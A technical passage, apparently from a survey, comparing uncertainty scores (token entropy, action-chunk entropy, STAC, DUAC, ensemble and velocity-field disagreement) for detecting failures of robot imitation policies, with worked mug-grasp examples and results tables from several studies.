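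Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, tested more policies and used 21 task splits instead of three. They tested three token-based policies, OpenVLA, π0-FAST and UniVLA, in simulation, and also used recordings of two real robot arms. Across five combinations of policy and benchmark, the ROC-AUC of average entropy was between 41% and 50% on both seen and unseen tasks. A running average over the rollout did slightly better in some cases, ranging from 44% to 57%.

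*SAFE* reported 59% for π0-FAST on unseen tasks, but Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured 46% using more splits. Rollout length can't explain the poor results on the real robots, because every rollout had 50 steps in one of those datasets and all rollouts of a task were equally long in the other.

Most of the values are a little below 50%, so entropy was if anything slightly lower in failed rollouts. This could happen if entropy is lower in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, or if the robot gets stuck and keeps generating the same confident command. The values are also close enough to chance level that there may be no real effect to explain.

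Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also describe a cause of high entropy that involves no choice between routes. While a robot moves with an empty gripper, it usually makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the policy learns to give both options equal probability, so the gripper token has an entropy of 0.69 nats throughout the movement. The researchers formalise this with a two-step task. The first action determines success, and the policy always chooses it correctly. The second action has no effect, and the policy picks it at random. Every attempt succeeds, but the second action has a probability of only one half, as it did for the expert. Even a perfect imitator's action probabilities therefore need not match its chance of success.

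In their experiments, small networks trained on rollout outcomes predicted failure much better from the same token probabilities than average entropy did. At least part of the problem therefore lies in reducing the probabilities to an average entropy.

### Policies for which entropy was useful

Valle and colleagues found more encouraging results. They ran OpenVLA, SpatialVLA (another token-based policy) and π0 on 500 simulated scenes for each of four tasks. Experts then graded the 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low quality. High-quality attempts were smooth and direct, while low-quality ones might include repeated drops or collisions.

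For SpatialVLA, higher average entropy went with lower quality on all four tasks, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.60. For π0, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 on three tasks and were slightly negative on the fourth. OpenVLA had a correlation of 0.44 when picking up an object and −0.08 when moving one object near another. It succeeded fewer than ten times on the other two tasks, too few for a reliable estimate.

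They also compared the entropy of failed attempts with that of each quality group. Their effect size is the probability that a successful attempt has higher entropy than a failed one, so the ROC-AUC is 100% minus the effect size. The table averages the groups, weighted by size, to give approximate values for all successes together, in per cent.

| Task | SpatialVLA | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
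| Pick up an object | 81 | 62 | 42 |
| Move one object near another | 54 | 69 | 40 |
| Put one object inside another | 57 | 42 | Too few successes |
| Put one object on another | 67 | 48 | Too few successes |

The 81% for SpatialVLA is far better than anything *SAFE* or Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found for average entropy, but most of this result comes from the best attempts. When SpatialVLA picked up an object, entropy separated failures from high-quality successes with a ROC-AUC of 90%, but from low-quality successes with only 48%. This suggests that entropy was tracking clumsy execution, which is common in both failures and poor successes. An operator who cares about damaged objects might want an alarm in both cases, even though a benchmark would count the alarms on successes as false.

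For OpenVLA, failures tended to have lower entropy than successes. Valle and colleagues observed that the robot often didn't move in failed attempts, and they suggest this may be because the policy could not locate the target object. If so, these attempts could be examples of case C, in which the policy outputs "don't move" with low entropy in a scene it can't handle. The study did not vary how familiar the scenes were, so this is a guess.

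Valle and colleagues conclude that the value of these measures depends on the policy and the task, and they expect failures to become easier to recognise as policies improve. OpenVLA was a hard test for the measures because it succeeded in at most 14% of attempts on any task in their study. But in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, it succeeded in about half of its attempts and entropy still did no better than chance, so a higher success rate alone evidently isn't enough to make entropy useful.

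### When entropy does rise with unfamiliarity

Case D may be common, since networks often spread their probability when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Entropy could then be a useful alarm even without a theoretical guarantee. Keller and colleagues tested how well this holds for SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy. They trained it on 30 simpler tasks and three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so it had no demonstrations of the other seven.

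SmolVLA has no action tokens, so the entropy of sampled action chunks was measured instead. The samples were more spread out on the seven tasks without demonstrations. Across the ten tasks, entropy tended to be higher where there were fewer demonstrations, as expected, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.64. Someone who tested the policy only at this stage could reasonably conclude that entropy detects missing data.

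Entropy's correlation fell to 0.21 after ten rounds of added demonstrations, by which point every task had some. A score based on disagreement between two separately trained policies still had a correlation of 0.82. Entropy had distinguished tasks with no demonstrations from tasks with many, but it was poor at distinguishing tasks with a few from tasks with many.

Keller and colleagues call this kind of agreement indirect. On a task without demonstrations, the policy has to extrapolate its estimate of how varied the demonstrators' actions would be. The entropy rises if this estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is too high, but the estimate could just as well be too low.

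This argument matters in practice because the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.21 within one experiment, and an operator would respond to an alarm by collecting demonstrations for weak tasks. The experiment covered only one small policy in one simulator, however, and other networks may extrapolate differently.

In the same experiment, Keller and colleagues computed token entropy from the vision-language part of SmolVLA. It had almost no relation to how often the policy succeeded on a task, with a rank correlation of −0.09 (higher is better). The entropy of sampled actions had a correlation of 0.43. The number of demonstrations for each task had a correlation of 0.82, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but this count is not available for a new task or an unfamiliar object.

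Most of these comparisons are between tasks. When Keller and colleagues looked within each task after the ten rounds, the entropy-based scores predicted failure at or below chance. No score did well in this test, partly because the outcome often changed when the same policy was rerun from the same starting position. The best score, which measured distance from the training demonstrations, had a ROC-AUC of 61%.

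## Measuring the spread within each way of acting

When half the demonstrators reached for the mug from the left and half from the right, a good policy produces two tight groups of grasps. A policy that has not learned where to grasp may scatter its actions instead. Several failure scores are computed from a batch of actions sampled from one policy, and are designed to increase with the scatter but not with the number of groups. If this works, it removes the false alarm in case B, where the scene is familiar and people demonstrated several ways to act.

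### Variance and entropy of sampled actions

When grasps cluster tightly on two opposite sides of the mug, their overall variance is large and grows with the square of the distance between the clusters. Tightening each cluster hardly reduces it.

Entropy over position bins does not depend on that distance, which is why Römer and colleagues preferred it in their 2025 study. They observe that the variety in demonstrations is usually discrete, so each sampled action should clearly belong to one of a few modes.

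The table compares the two measures for the sideways position of a grasp. The samples are spread evenly over the widths given, and the 1-centimetre bins line up with the edges of each group. One bit is 0.69 nats.

| Sampled positions | Variance (cm²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One grasp, 1 cm wide | 0.08 | 0 |
| Two grasps, each 1 cm wide, centres 8 cm apart | 16.08 | 1.00 |
| One strip, 14 cm wide | 16.33 | 3.81 |
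| Two grasps, each 3 cm wide, centres 8 cm apart | 16.75 | 2.58 |
| One strip, 6 cm wide | 3.00 | 2.58 |

The two precise grasps and the 14-centimetre strip have almost the same variance, but the strip's entropy is nearly four times as high. However, two loose grasps and a 6-centimetre strip have the same entropy, because both fill six bins.

The same problem came up earlier, where two good grasps had an entropy of 1.73 nats and a single broad spread had 1.79. In bits, these are 2.50 and 2.58, so sampling and binning the actions doesn't widen the gap. Wider bins don't help either, because with 3-centimetre bins the two loose grasps and the 6-centimetre strip both have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy separates a confused policy from a versatile one only if the confused policy covers much more space than all the good grasps together.

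### Action-chunk entropy

Römer and colleagues used this idea to build a score called action-chunk entropy, or ACE. Each time the policy plans, the monitor draws a batch of action chunks from the same observation. In their experiments, each batch had 30 to 256 chunks, and each chunk covered 8 or 16 future steps.

For each future step, the monitor collects the hand positions that the sampled chunks predict and sorts them into a grid of cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of positions in successful calibration rollouts. If p_c is the share of samples in cell c, the entropy at future step i is

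E_i = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

and ACE is the sum E₁ + … + E_H over all H steps in the chunk. To avoid reacting to a single unusual moment, the monitor then adds up the ACE values from a window of recent planning steps.

ACE reduces the influence of valid alternatives but does not remove it. Suppose a chunk has 16 steps and the routes to the two sides of the mug separate after the sixth. A policy with two sharp routes has an entropy of 0 at each of the first six steps and 1 bit at each of the other ten, so its ACE is 10 bits. If it instead scattered its samples evenly over 14 cells at each of those ten steps, its ACE would be 38 bits.

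Calculating the entropy separately for each step requires far fewer samples than a single histogram over whole chunks, where the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of steps. However, ACE does not account for how the steps are connected. By the chain rule, a choice between two sides adds only 1 bit to the entropy of the whole chunk, but ACE counts that bit at every step where the routes are apart. ACE would also be 10 bits for a policy whose chunks jumped at random between left and right at each step, since half of the samples would still be on each side at every step.

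ACE uses only the position of the hand, so it is unaffected by random gripper commands during free motion, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues identified as a harmless source of token entropy. It also does not measure uncertainty about when to close the gripper or how to turn the wrist, which could cause a failed grasp. Römer and colleagues also tried using full poses, which include orientation, but saw no improvement.

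### Comparing consecutive plans

STAC, short for statistical temporal action consistency, is the score that jumps when a policy chooses a side. It compares the overlapping parts of two consecutive batches of chunks using a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearby action sequences and close to 0 for two that are far apart. If x and x′ are samples from the old plan and y and y′ are samples from the new one, the squared difference is

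D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average over pairs of samples.

In the mug example, suppose k is 1 for two chunks on the same side and 0 for two on opposite sides. The old plan is split evenly between left and right, and the new one goes entirely left. The average similarity is ½ within the old plan, 1 within the new one and ½ between them, so D² = ½ + 1 − 2 × ½ = ½.

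A policy that planned to go left and now plans to go right has D² = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so STAC could detect a complete reversal even with a threshold high enough to allow for ordinary choices. But if the policy scatters its samples in the same way at every step, D² is 0, so STAC can miss a policy that is consistently confused.

### Results in five environments

Römer and colleagues compared ACE and STAC on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, and on pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel with real robots. For the stacking task, they counted a rollout as successful once one block was in the target area. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as the block size, the rope's initial position and the chair's starting pose.

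The table gives the results in per cent.

| Task | Failures ACE detected | Successes ACE flagged | ACE, balanced accuracy | STAC, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 76 | 46 | 65 | 48 |
| Stacking blocks | 84 | 39 | 73 | 66 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 99 | 57 | 71 | 71 |
| Folding a pretzel | 100 | 36 | 82 | 67 |
| Pushing a chair | 100 | 40 | 80 | 88 |
| Average | 92 | 44 | 74 | 68 |

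ACE had its largest advantages in sorting and pretzel folding, two of the tasks that Römer and colleagues describe as highly multimodal. STAC did better in the chair task. The pretzel folding and chair tasks each had only 20 test rollouts.

ACE had a higher average but raised many more false alarms. On the sorting robot, it flagged 44% of successful rollouts, compared with 17% for STAC, which detected only 52% of failures.

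The two scores also used different thresholds. For each method, the researchers picked the window length and type of threshold that gave the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning across all five environments. They used a constant conformal threshold for STAC and the more sensitive time-varying threshold, which has no false-alarm guarantee, for ACE. The difference between 74% and 68% therefore reflects the thresholds as well as the scores.

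The monitor summed ACE over a window of 45 planning steps. The longest rollouts had 38 planning steps in the T-block task and 22 in the chair task, so in both tasks the sum always went back to the start of the rollout. A branch that lasts a few steps contributes little to such a sum, so some of ACE's tolerance for valid alternatives may come from the long window.

### Weaker results in 2026

Lee and Har compared ACE with the plain variance of the same sampled chunks. They tested both on π0.5, a flow-matching policy, in LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed object positions, object appearance or surroundings. Across 12 groups of 500 rollouts, the average ROC-AUC was 84% for ACE and 81% for variance. Both had a balanced accuracy of 71% with a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts from ordinary LIBERO.

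ACE had a higher ROC-AUC than variance in all six groups based on LIBERO's goal and long-task collections, while variance scored higher in four of the other six groups. Long tasks tend to offer more choices, such as which object to move first, so we would expect roughly this pattern if entropy handles valid alternatives better. However, Lee and Har did not count the alternatives in each task, and their variance measure also covered the rotation and the gripper, which ACE leaves out.

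They drew only five chunks per observation. Five samples can fill at most five cells, so the entropy at any step could not exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A policy scattered over five cells and one scattered over fifty could then get the same score.

The ranking reversed on a real robot. Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Over 50 rollouts, ACE had a ROC-AUC of 72%, the lowest of the five methods tested, while variance had 80%. With one cup and one box, there were probably few distinct ways to do the task, and variance has little disadvantage when the samples form a single group.

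In their 2026 work on flow-based policies, Römer and colleagues retested ACE and STAC, this time with the same type of constant threshold for both. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. LIBERO-Plus is another modified version of LIBERO, with changes to the camera, lighting and other conditions.

| Test | ACE | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block, no changed conditions | 55 | 55 |
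| LIBERO-Plus | 75 | 70 |
| Real robot, new objects in the background | 54 | 43 |

ACE was at least as good as STAC in all three tests, but it was close to chance in two of them. On the real robot, it detected 22% of failures and flagged 15% of successes. In the T-block task, it detected 23% of failures, compared with 99% in the 2025 study. The stricter threshold probably accounts for part of this drop, since ACE also flagged only 14% of successes instead of 57%. The policies were different too, and the new ones had learned from only 50 demonstrations.

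In the new implementation, Römer and colleagues also set the cell size to 3% of the range of the current samples, instead of fixing it with calibration rollouts. Samples spread evenly over any range then fill about 33 cells and have an entropy of about 5 bits, whether the range is 14 centimetres or 1 millimetre. Two groups that are each 1 millimetre wide and 8 centimetres apart would fill two to four cells and have an entropy of 1 to 2 bits. With enough samples, a single precise grasp therefore has a higher entropy than a choice between two.

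Römer and colleagues report that this version worked better than fixed cells in their experiments. But it measures something different from the original ACE, so the 2026 results are not a clean test of that method.

They also checked whether ACE at the start of a task was higher for tasks on which the policy often failed. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.31 for SmolVLA, 0.14 for a larger VLA called X-VLA and −0.29 for FastWAM, a policy built on a video model. For FastWAM, ACE tended to be higher on the tasks the policy did well. ACE may have had so little to do with difficulty because all the choices about order and route are still open at the start of a task.

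### Grouping the samples first

Another approach is to cluster the sampled actions before calculating an entropy. Clustering a language model's answers by meaning removes differences in wording. Clustering grasps of the mug removes small differences between grasps on the same side but keeps the choice of side, which a monitor should ignore.

The chain rule shows how to use the clusters differently:

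total entropy = entropy of the choice of cluster + average entropy within a cluster.

In the earlier example, the policy with two good grasps had a total entropy of 1.73 nats, with 0.69 from the choice of side and 1.04 from the exact spot. The other policy's single broad spread over six neighbouring bins forms one cluster, so all of its 1.79 nats are within that cluster. If the monitor uses only the entropy within clusters, the gap between the two policies grows from 0.06 nats to 0.75. The entropy of the choice of cluster would be misleading, because it is higher for the good policy (0.69 nats) than for the other (0).

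Measuring this spread correctly depends on finding the right clusters. Suppose ten samples are spaced 1.4 centimetres apart along a strip, and the algorithm joins neighbours that are closer than some cut-off. A cut-off of 2 centimetres puts them all in one cluster with a high spread. A cut-off of 1 centimetre puts each sample in its own cluster with zero spread, so a scattered policy would look like one with ten precise ways of acting.

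Fitting a mixture of bell curves avoids the hard boundaries between clusters. If curve k has weight w_k, mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, and μ̄ is the overall mean, then the total variance is

Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ̄)².

The first sum is the average variance within the curves, and the second is the variance between them. A monitor meant to ignore valid alternatives would use the first. Some policies, called mixture density networks, output the weights, means and standard deviations directly, so the monitor does not need to draw samples.

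The number of curves affects the measured spread in the same way as the cut-off. If each curve covers an equal section of the 14-centimetre strip, the variance within the curves is 4.08 square centimetres with two curves, 1.02 with four and 0.33 with seven. With enough curves, the scattered policy looks about as precise as one with a few good grasps. A penalty for extra curves would help, but with few samples it may also merge two grasps that people demonstrated.

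### The spread around one chosen trajectory

A flow-matching policy lets researchers measure the spread within one way of acting without first finding the clusters. The policy gradually turns noise into an action chunk. Early in this process, the chunk could still become a left or right grasp, but near the end it is already close to one of them and only the details can still change.

Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure what is still open at that late stage. Their method is called DUAC. As before, τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, and a_τ is the partly finished action at stage τ. For an action a that consists of a single number, the remaining variance is

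Var(a | a_τ) = [(1−τ)²/τ] · [1 + (1−τ)s],

where s is the slope of the policy's learned velocity at a_τ. A negative slope means that neighbouring partly finished actions are moving towards each other, so the final action is more certain. For a whole chunk, s becomes a sum of slopes known as the divergence of the velocity field. Ben-Ami and colleagues estimate it from a single generated chunk by testing how the velocity changes along 40 random directions.

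An example with two grasps shows why this can ignore the second one. Suppose the grasps are at −1 and +1, in units of 4 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 4 millimetres, and training has produced an ideal velocity field. Ben-Ami and colleagues evaluate their score at τ = 0.9, when the action is clearly moving toward one grasp. The slope is then −5.0 and the remaining variance is 0.0055. A policy with only one grasp of the same precision gets the same score, although the total variance is 1.01 with two grasps and 0.01 with one.

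A single broad bell curve with the same variance as the two grasps combined, 1.01, gives a slope of +1.0 and a remaining variance of 0.0122, about twice as high as for the precise grasps. DUAC therefore ranks the policies correctly, but the difference is small given that the broad curve has about 100 times the variance of a single grasp. So little noise is left at τ = 0.9 that a bell curve of any width would score below 0.0124.

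Measuring earlier would not solve this, because at τ = 0.5 the policy has not settled on a side. The average remaining variance is about 0.45 for the two grasps and 0.50 for the broad curve, so the choice of side counts almost as much as real confusion.

Ben-Ami and colleagues used DUAC to decide how many actions of a chunk the robot should carry out before replanning. They calculated the score for each future action, averaged it over the first action, the first two, and so on, and had the robot replan where this average rose most sharply. They compared DUAC with adaptive action chunking (AAC), which applies the same rule to an entropy estimated from 20 sampled chunks. AAC derives this entropy from the samples' covariance, so the entropy, like variance, grows with the distance between valid alternatives.

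At the start of LIBERO's task with two moka pots, where the robot can begin with either pot, AAC's entropy was much higher than in the other long tasks, while DUAC's score was only slightly higher. Over 100 rollouts, the robot planned 58.0 times per attempt with AAC and 49.5 times with DUAC, or 14.7% fewer. It succeeded in 75% of attempts with either method, so AAC's additional planning brought no benefit.

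This is one of the few experiments on robot uncertainty to use a task with known alternatives. But DUAC also reduced planning by about 9% across LIBERO-PRO as a whole, so the two pots may not explain the entire reduction. In another simulator, RoboCasa, Ben-Ami and colleagues found that DUAC reduced planning by 9% when the robot opened a single door and by 19% when it opened a double door. Success at the double door also rose from 36% to 62%, and successful attempts usually end sooner, which by itself would reduce the number of plans.

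These results do not show that DUAC is better than ACE, because AAC's entropy behaves like variance, while ACE is less sensitive to the distance between alternatives. The results also concern when to replan, and Ben-Ami and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or measure how many failures DUAC would detect.

### The four cases

Case D needs two versions here because a policy that has never seen a teapot could split its actions between two precise grasps or scatter them over a wide area. The table's last column represents both DUAC and the spread within correctly identified clusters.

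| Case | Sampled grasps | Variance | ACE | Spread within each way of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, one way | One tight group | Low | Low | Low |
| B: familiar, several ways | Two tight groups | High | Slightly raised | Low |
| C: unfamiliar, confident | One tight group | Low | Low | Low |
| D: unfamiliar, evenly split | Two tight groups | High | Slightly raised | Low |
| D: unfamiliar, scattered | No clear groups | High | High | High |

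Measuring the spread within each way of acting removes the false alarm in case B. It also removes the alarm about missing data that variance would have raised in the evenly split version of case D, because the sampled grasps are the same in both cases. No score in the table flags case C, since the sampled grasps are as tightly clustered for the teapot as for the mug beside the wall.

Lee and Har's results include a possible example of case C. When they moved the objects in one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of attempts. The ROC-AUC was 43% for ACE and 48% for variance, so failed attempts tended to have no more spread than successful ones. A policy that confidently reached for the objects' old positions would produce this result. In a different group, Lee and Har saw the robot put a bowl where the plate had been in the original task. But the ROC-AUC in that group was 84%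 for ACE and 94% for variance, so a memorised movement does not always come with low spread. The robot may start confidently and become less certain once the scene no longer matches what it learned.

Ben-Ami and colleagues found that DUAC's average score rose steadily as they moved the objects further in the same collection of tasks, while the success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.2%. This is consistent with Lee and Har's result, because an average can rise with the size of the shift even if the score poorly predicts which attempts will fail at any one size. The rise was clearest at τ = 0.5, the earliest stage tested. At that stage in the mug example, a valid choice between two grasps counts almost as much as confusion, so a monitor may have to give up some sensitivity to unfamiliar scenes to ignore valid alternatives.

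Römer and colleagues (2025) also compared successful rollouts under changed conditions with failed rollouts under familiar ones, and found that ACE was higher on average in the failures. This is useful for an operator who does not want an alarm every time the robot copes with something new, but it makes ACE a poor indicator of where training data are missing. Their full system raises an alarm only if ACE is high and the observations look unfamiliar, so in case C a low ACE would block the alarm even if the system detected that the teapot was new.

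## Disagreement between models

A policy that grasps a teapot as confidently and precisely as a familiar mug (case C) passes every test based only on its own actions. A second policy trained on the same demonstrations might grasp the teapot from the other side. The mug demonstrations train both policies towards the same action distribution for mugs, but no training example teaches them to agree on teapots. Researchers therefore use disagreement between models to estimate the mutual information, the epistemic part of the total uncertainty.

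For M models with distributions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the estimate is

I ≈ (1/M) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄).

With two models, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the models put all their probability on different actions. Many scores compare the models with each other rather than with their average distribution, because the average is awkward to work with when actions are continuous. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out that the average pairwise divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information. For models that give (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the mutual information is 0.19 nats and the pairwise average is 0.42, if the average includes each model's zero divergence from itself. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pairwise average is infinite. A pairwise score can rank scenes by disagreement, but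 its value does not measure how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

### Comparing sampled actions

Measuring the distance between actions sampled from each model again confuses entropy with epistemic uncertainty, although it seems simpler. Two models that both split their probability evenly between the left and right of a mug will sample different sides half the time, even though the KL divergence between them is zero. The table shows this for grasps 8 centimetres apart.

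| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average distance between sampled grasps (cm) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 5.4 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 8.0 | 0.69 |

Two draws from a single evenly split model are also 4 centimetres apart on average, so the second model adds nothing to the distance in the second row. A correct comparison subtracts the spread within each model, as STAC's formula for comparing consecutive plans does. Given enough samples, that formula would work just as well for two models at the same moment. Comparing the models' mean actions also gives zero in the second row, but it would still give zero if one model split evenly between the sides and the other drove the hand straight into the middle of the mug.

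In DAgger methods, an expert takes over when the robot gets into difficulty, and the corrections become training data. The ensemble version calls the expert when the actions of several policies vary too much. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) showed the problem with this in a simple navigation task, where an agent could reach its goal by going clockwise or counter-clockwise around a circle. The researchers compared three regions over 100 runs: the two paths, the point where they divide, and places far from either path. The variation between policies separated the paths from the unfamiliar places, but it failed at the dividing point, where the policies disagreed even though the demonstrations covered it.

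Lee and colleagues explain that each policy can be certain of its own plan while the plans differ. Each policy may have learned both directions and drawn one at random, in which case comparing their distributions instead of the sampled plans would remove the false alarm. Or each may have learned only one direction, as policies often do when demonstrations are sparse. If two policies learned opposite directions, their distributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and even the exact mutual information is 0.69 nats. This disagreement is epistemic by definition, since more demonstrations of the same scene would bring both policies to an even split, but it is harmless because either direction leads to the goal.

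Their remedy uses a single diffusion policy instead of comparing policies. The robot generates an action sequence with the policy, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict the noise. The prediction error, averaged over noise samples and noise levels, is the diffusion loss that the policy was trained to reduce. The policy was trained on both ways around the circle, so the loss should be small whichever way the robot goes. The robot asks for help when the loss stays above a chosen quantile of the training losses for several consecutive steps.

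Lee and colleagues trained policies to about 50% success on three simulated tasks with camera images and ran 100 episodes of each task. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block, one expert was rewarded for turning the block clockwise and another for turning it counter-clockwise. The diffusion loss had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 42.7% higher than that of an ensemble of five policies.

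The diffusion loss may not help much in case C, however. If a policy puts all its probability on one grasp for the teapot, it can recover the noise by subtracting that grasp from the noisy version, so its error is close to zero. The loss rises in unfamiliar scenes only if the network's predictions are scattered or inconsistent.

### Fixing the choice before comparing

Another way to keep multimodal demonstrations from distorting the comparison between models is to choose among the demonstrated behaviors before the models predict actions. *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built to collect demonstrations with less human effort. A high-level network proposes a subgoal, an image of how the scene should look some steps later, and an ensemble of low-level policies predicts the actions that lead there.

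The system computes two scores. The variance between sampled subgoals measures uncertainty about the task, for example when a pan of vegetables goes on the stove in some demonstrations and in the oven in others. Disagreement among the low-level policies indicates whether the state is unfamiliar. These policies take the subgoal as an input, so a choice between stove and oven should not make them disagree, but they could still disagree when two different grasps lead to the same subgoal.

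Dass and colleagues ask the operator to take over if either score is high, because in both situations someone has to decide what the robot does next. They set the two thresholds by inspecting about five trajectories. In a study with 16 participants, the system reduced mental load and increased the number of demonstrations collected. The study evaluated the whole system, so it does not show how well the two scores distinguished having several valid actions from not knowing what to do.

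### Mutual information for each token

In a token policy, the tokens already chosen can play the role of PATO's subgoal. At position l, the mutual information is

I(q_l; θ | q₁, …, q_{l−1}, c) = H(p̄(q_l | q₁, …, q_{l−1}, c)) − E_θ[H(p_θ(q_l | q₁, …, q_{l−1}, c))].

All models must predict each token from the same earlier tokens. Suppose two policies agree that going left or right of the mug is equally likely, and that each side requires its own wrist angle. If the robot has chosen the left, both policies predict the left-hand wrist angle, and the mutual information is zero at both the side token and the wrist token. If each policy instead generated its own sequence, and one went left while the other went right, their wrist tokens would differ.

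The disagreement score also depends on how the models are weighted in the average p̄. The exact calculation weights each policy by the probability it gave to the earlier tokens. If two policies give left and right probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the robot goes left, the second policy has zero weight for the rest of the sequence. Malinin and Gales got better results by weighting all models equally at every token, even though the average of the resulting scores does not converge to the exact mutual information of the sequence.

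One test of these measures used an ensemble of ten models that translated English into German. Translation resembles a task with several good grasps because a sentence usually has many correct translations. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in per cent, for telling unfamiliar inputs from ordinary English news. Entropy is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Reverse mutual information uses KL(p̄ ‖ p_i) instead of KL(p_i ‖ p̄).

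| Unfamiliar input | Entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 66 | 73 | 75 |
| English with scrambled word order | 83 | 97 | 97 |
| German | 41 | 76 | 89 |
| French | 27 | 65 | 80 |

The ensemble copied French and German sentences straight into the output with high confidence, which is a clear example of case C. Entropy ranked these sentences as less uncertain than the familiar English ones. Disagreement between the models still detected most of the foreign sentences, but with the exact weighting, the ROC-AUC of the mutual information for French was only 23%.

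Entropy, however, was better than disagreement at finding poor translations of familiar English. The best entropy-based measure scored 46 and the best measure of disagreement scored 29, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 100 (perfect). For a robot, this would mean disagreement is better suited to finding gaps in the demonstrations than to predicting every kind of failure.

There seems to be no published test of per-token mutual information on an autoregressive VLA. Researchers typically combine token entropies from a single policy into one statistic, as Tang and colleagues describe, and Karli and colleagues also used a single π0-FAST policy. For language models, the tools already exist. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) includes mutual information and pairwise divergence among its token-level measures. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several small low-rank adapters to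 one frozen language model and scores each finished output with all of them in a single pass. The same approach should suit a policy like π0-FAST, because another model can score a finished chunk in parallel, even though generating the chunk takes one step per token.

### Velocity-field disagreement

Flow-matching policies do not output probabilities, so comparing their distributions looks much harder. Römer and colleagues found a way around this in their 2026 work. They proved that the divergence between two such policies depends only on the difference between their velocity fields:

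KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ τ/(1−τ) · E[‖v₁(a_τ) − v₂(a_τ)‖²] dτ.

Here a_τ is a partly finished action that the first policy has produced at stage τ, and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities that the two policies would apply to it.

The proof tracks the divergence as noise is turned into a finished action. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero at τ = 0. It then grows at a rate equal to the average product of the difference between the policies' velocities and the difference between the slopes of their log-probabilities. For this kind of flow, the slope at a_τ is (τv − a_τ)/(1−τ). The difference between the slopes is therefore τ/(1−τ) times the difference between the velocities, which gives the squared term in the formula.

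To compute velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the monitor generates a few action chunks with one of the two policies. At each of ten stages, it evaluates both policies at the same partly finished chunk, squares the difference between their outputs and applies the weight. It then repeats this with the policies swapped and averages the results.

If two policies have learned the same even split between left and right grasps, their velocity fields are the same and the score is zero, regardless of which side each noise sample leads to. The score also depends on precision. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². A shift of 4 millimetres gives 0.5 nats if σ is 4 millimetres, but only 0.02 nats if σ is 2 centimetres. Two precise policies that choose opposite sides of the mug have a divergence of 200 nats,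 although the mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats.

Römer and colleagues first tested VFD on artificial data in which every input had two equally common kinds of answer. They trained five models on inputs from a ring-shaped region. The VFD score was high for inputs far from the ring and resembled the models' true error, so it could identify unfamiliar inputs even though each input had two valid answers.

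In one study of large robot policies, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model twice on the same demonstrations, in a different random order each time. As they added demonstrations over 15 rounds, they measured how strongly the two models' disagreement at the start of each LIBERO-10 task correlated with the policy's success rate. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means higher uncertainty always went with lower success.

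| Policy | Distance between sampled actions | Spread of actions from the same noise | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| X-VLA | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| FastWAM | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

All three scores compare models from the same ensembles. The score that draws separate noise for each model was the worst for every policy, as expected from the mug example, and giving the models the same noise made up much of the difference. The formulas also differ in other ways, so random choices between modes may not explain the whole gap. The number of demonstrations also varied greatly between tasks, which may explain much of what VFD measured.

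Token entropy had a correlation of only 0.10 for SmolVLA, but this result is weak evidence about policies such as OpenVLA. SmolVLA has no action tokens, so the entropy again came from its vision-language part, averaged over the images, the robot's state and the instruction. A fair comparison between disagreement and action-token entropy would need an ensemble of autoregressive policies.

VFD detected failures with an average balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 61% for ACE. VFD reached 64% when the robot pushed a T-shaped block, 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on a real robot with new objects in the background. It flagged 19% of successful rollouts, while two detectors that only check whether observations look unfamiliar flagged 42% and 46%. This suggests that the two policies often agreed when a change in the scene did not matter for the task.

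The monitor with two models added 89 milliseconds per chunk to the policy's own 170. On the real robot, using four models raised accuracy from 73% to 78% and added 251 milliseconds. Evaluating a single chunk at a single stage with two models added 32 milliseconds and still reached 70% accuracy.

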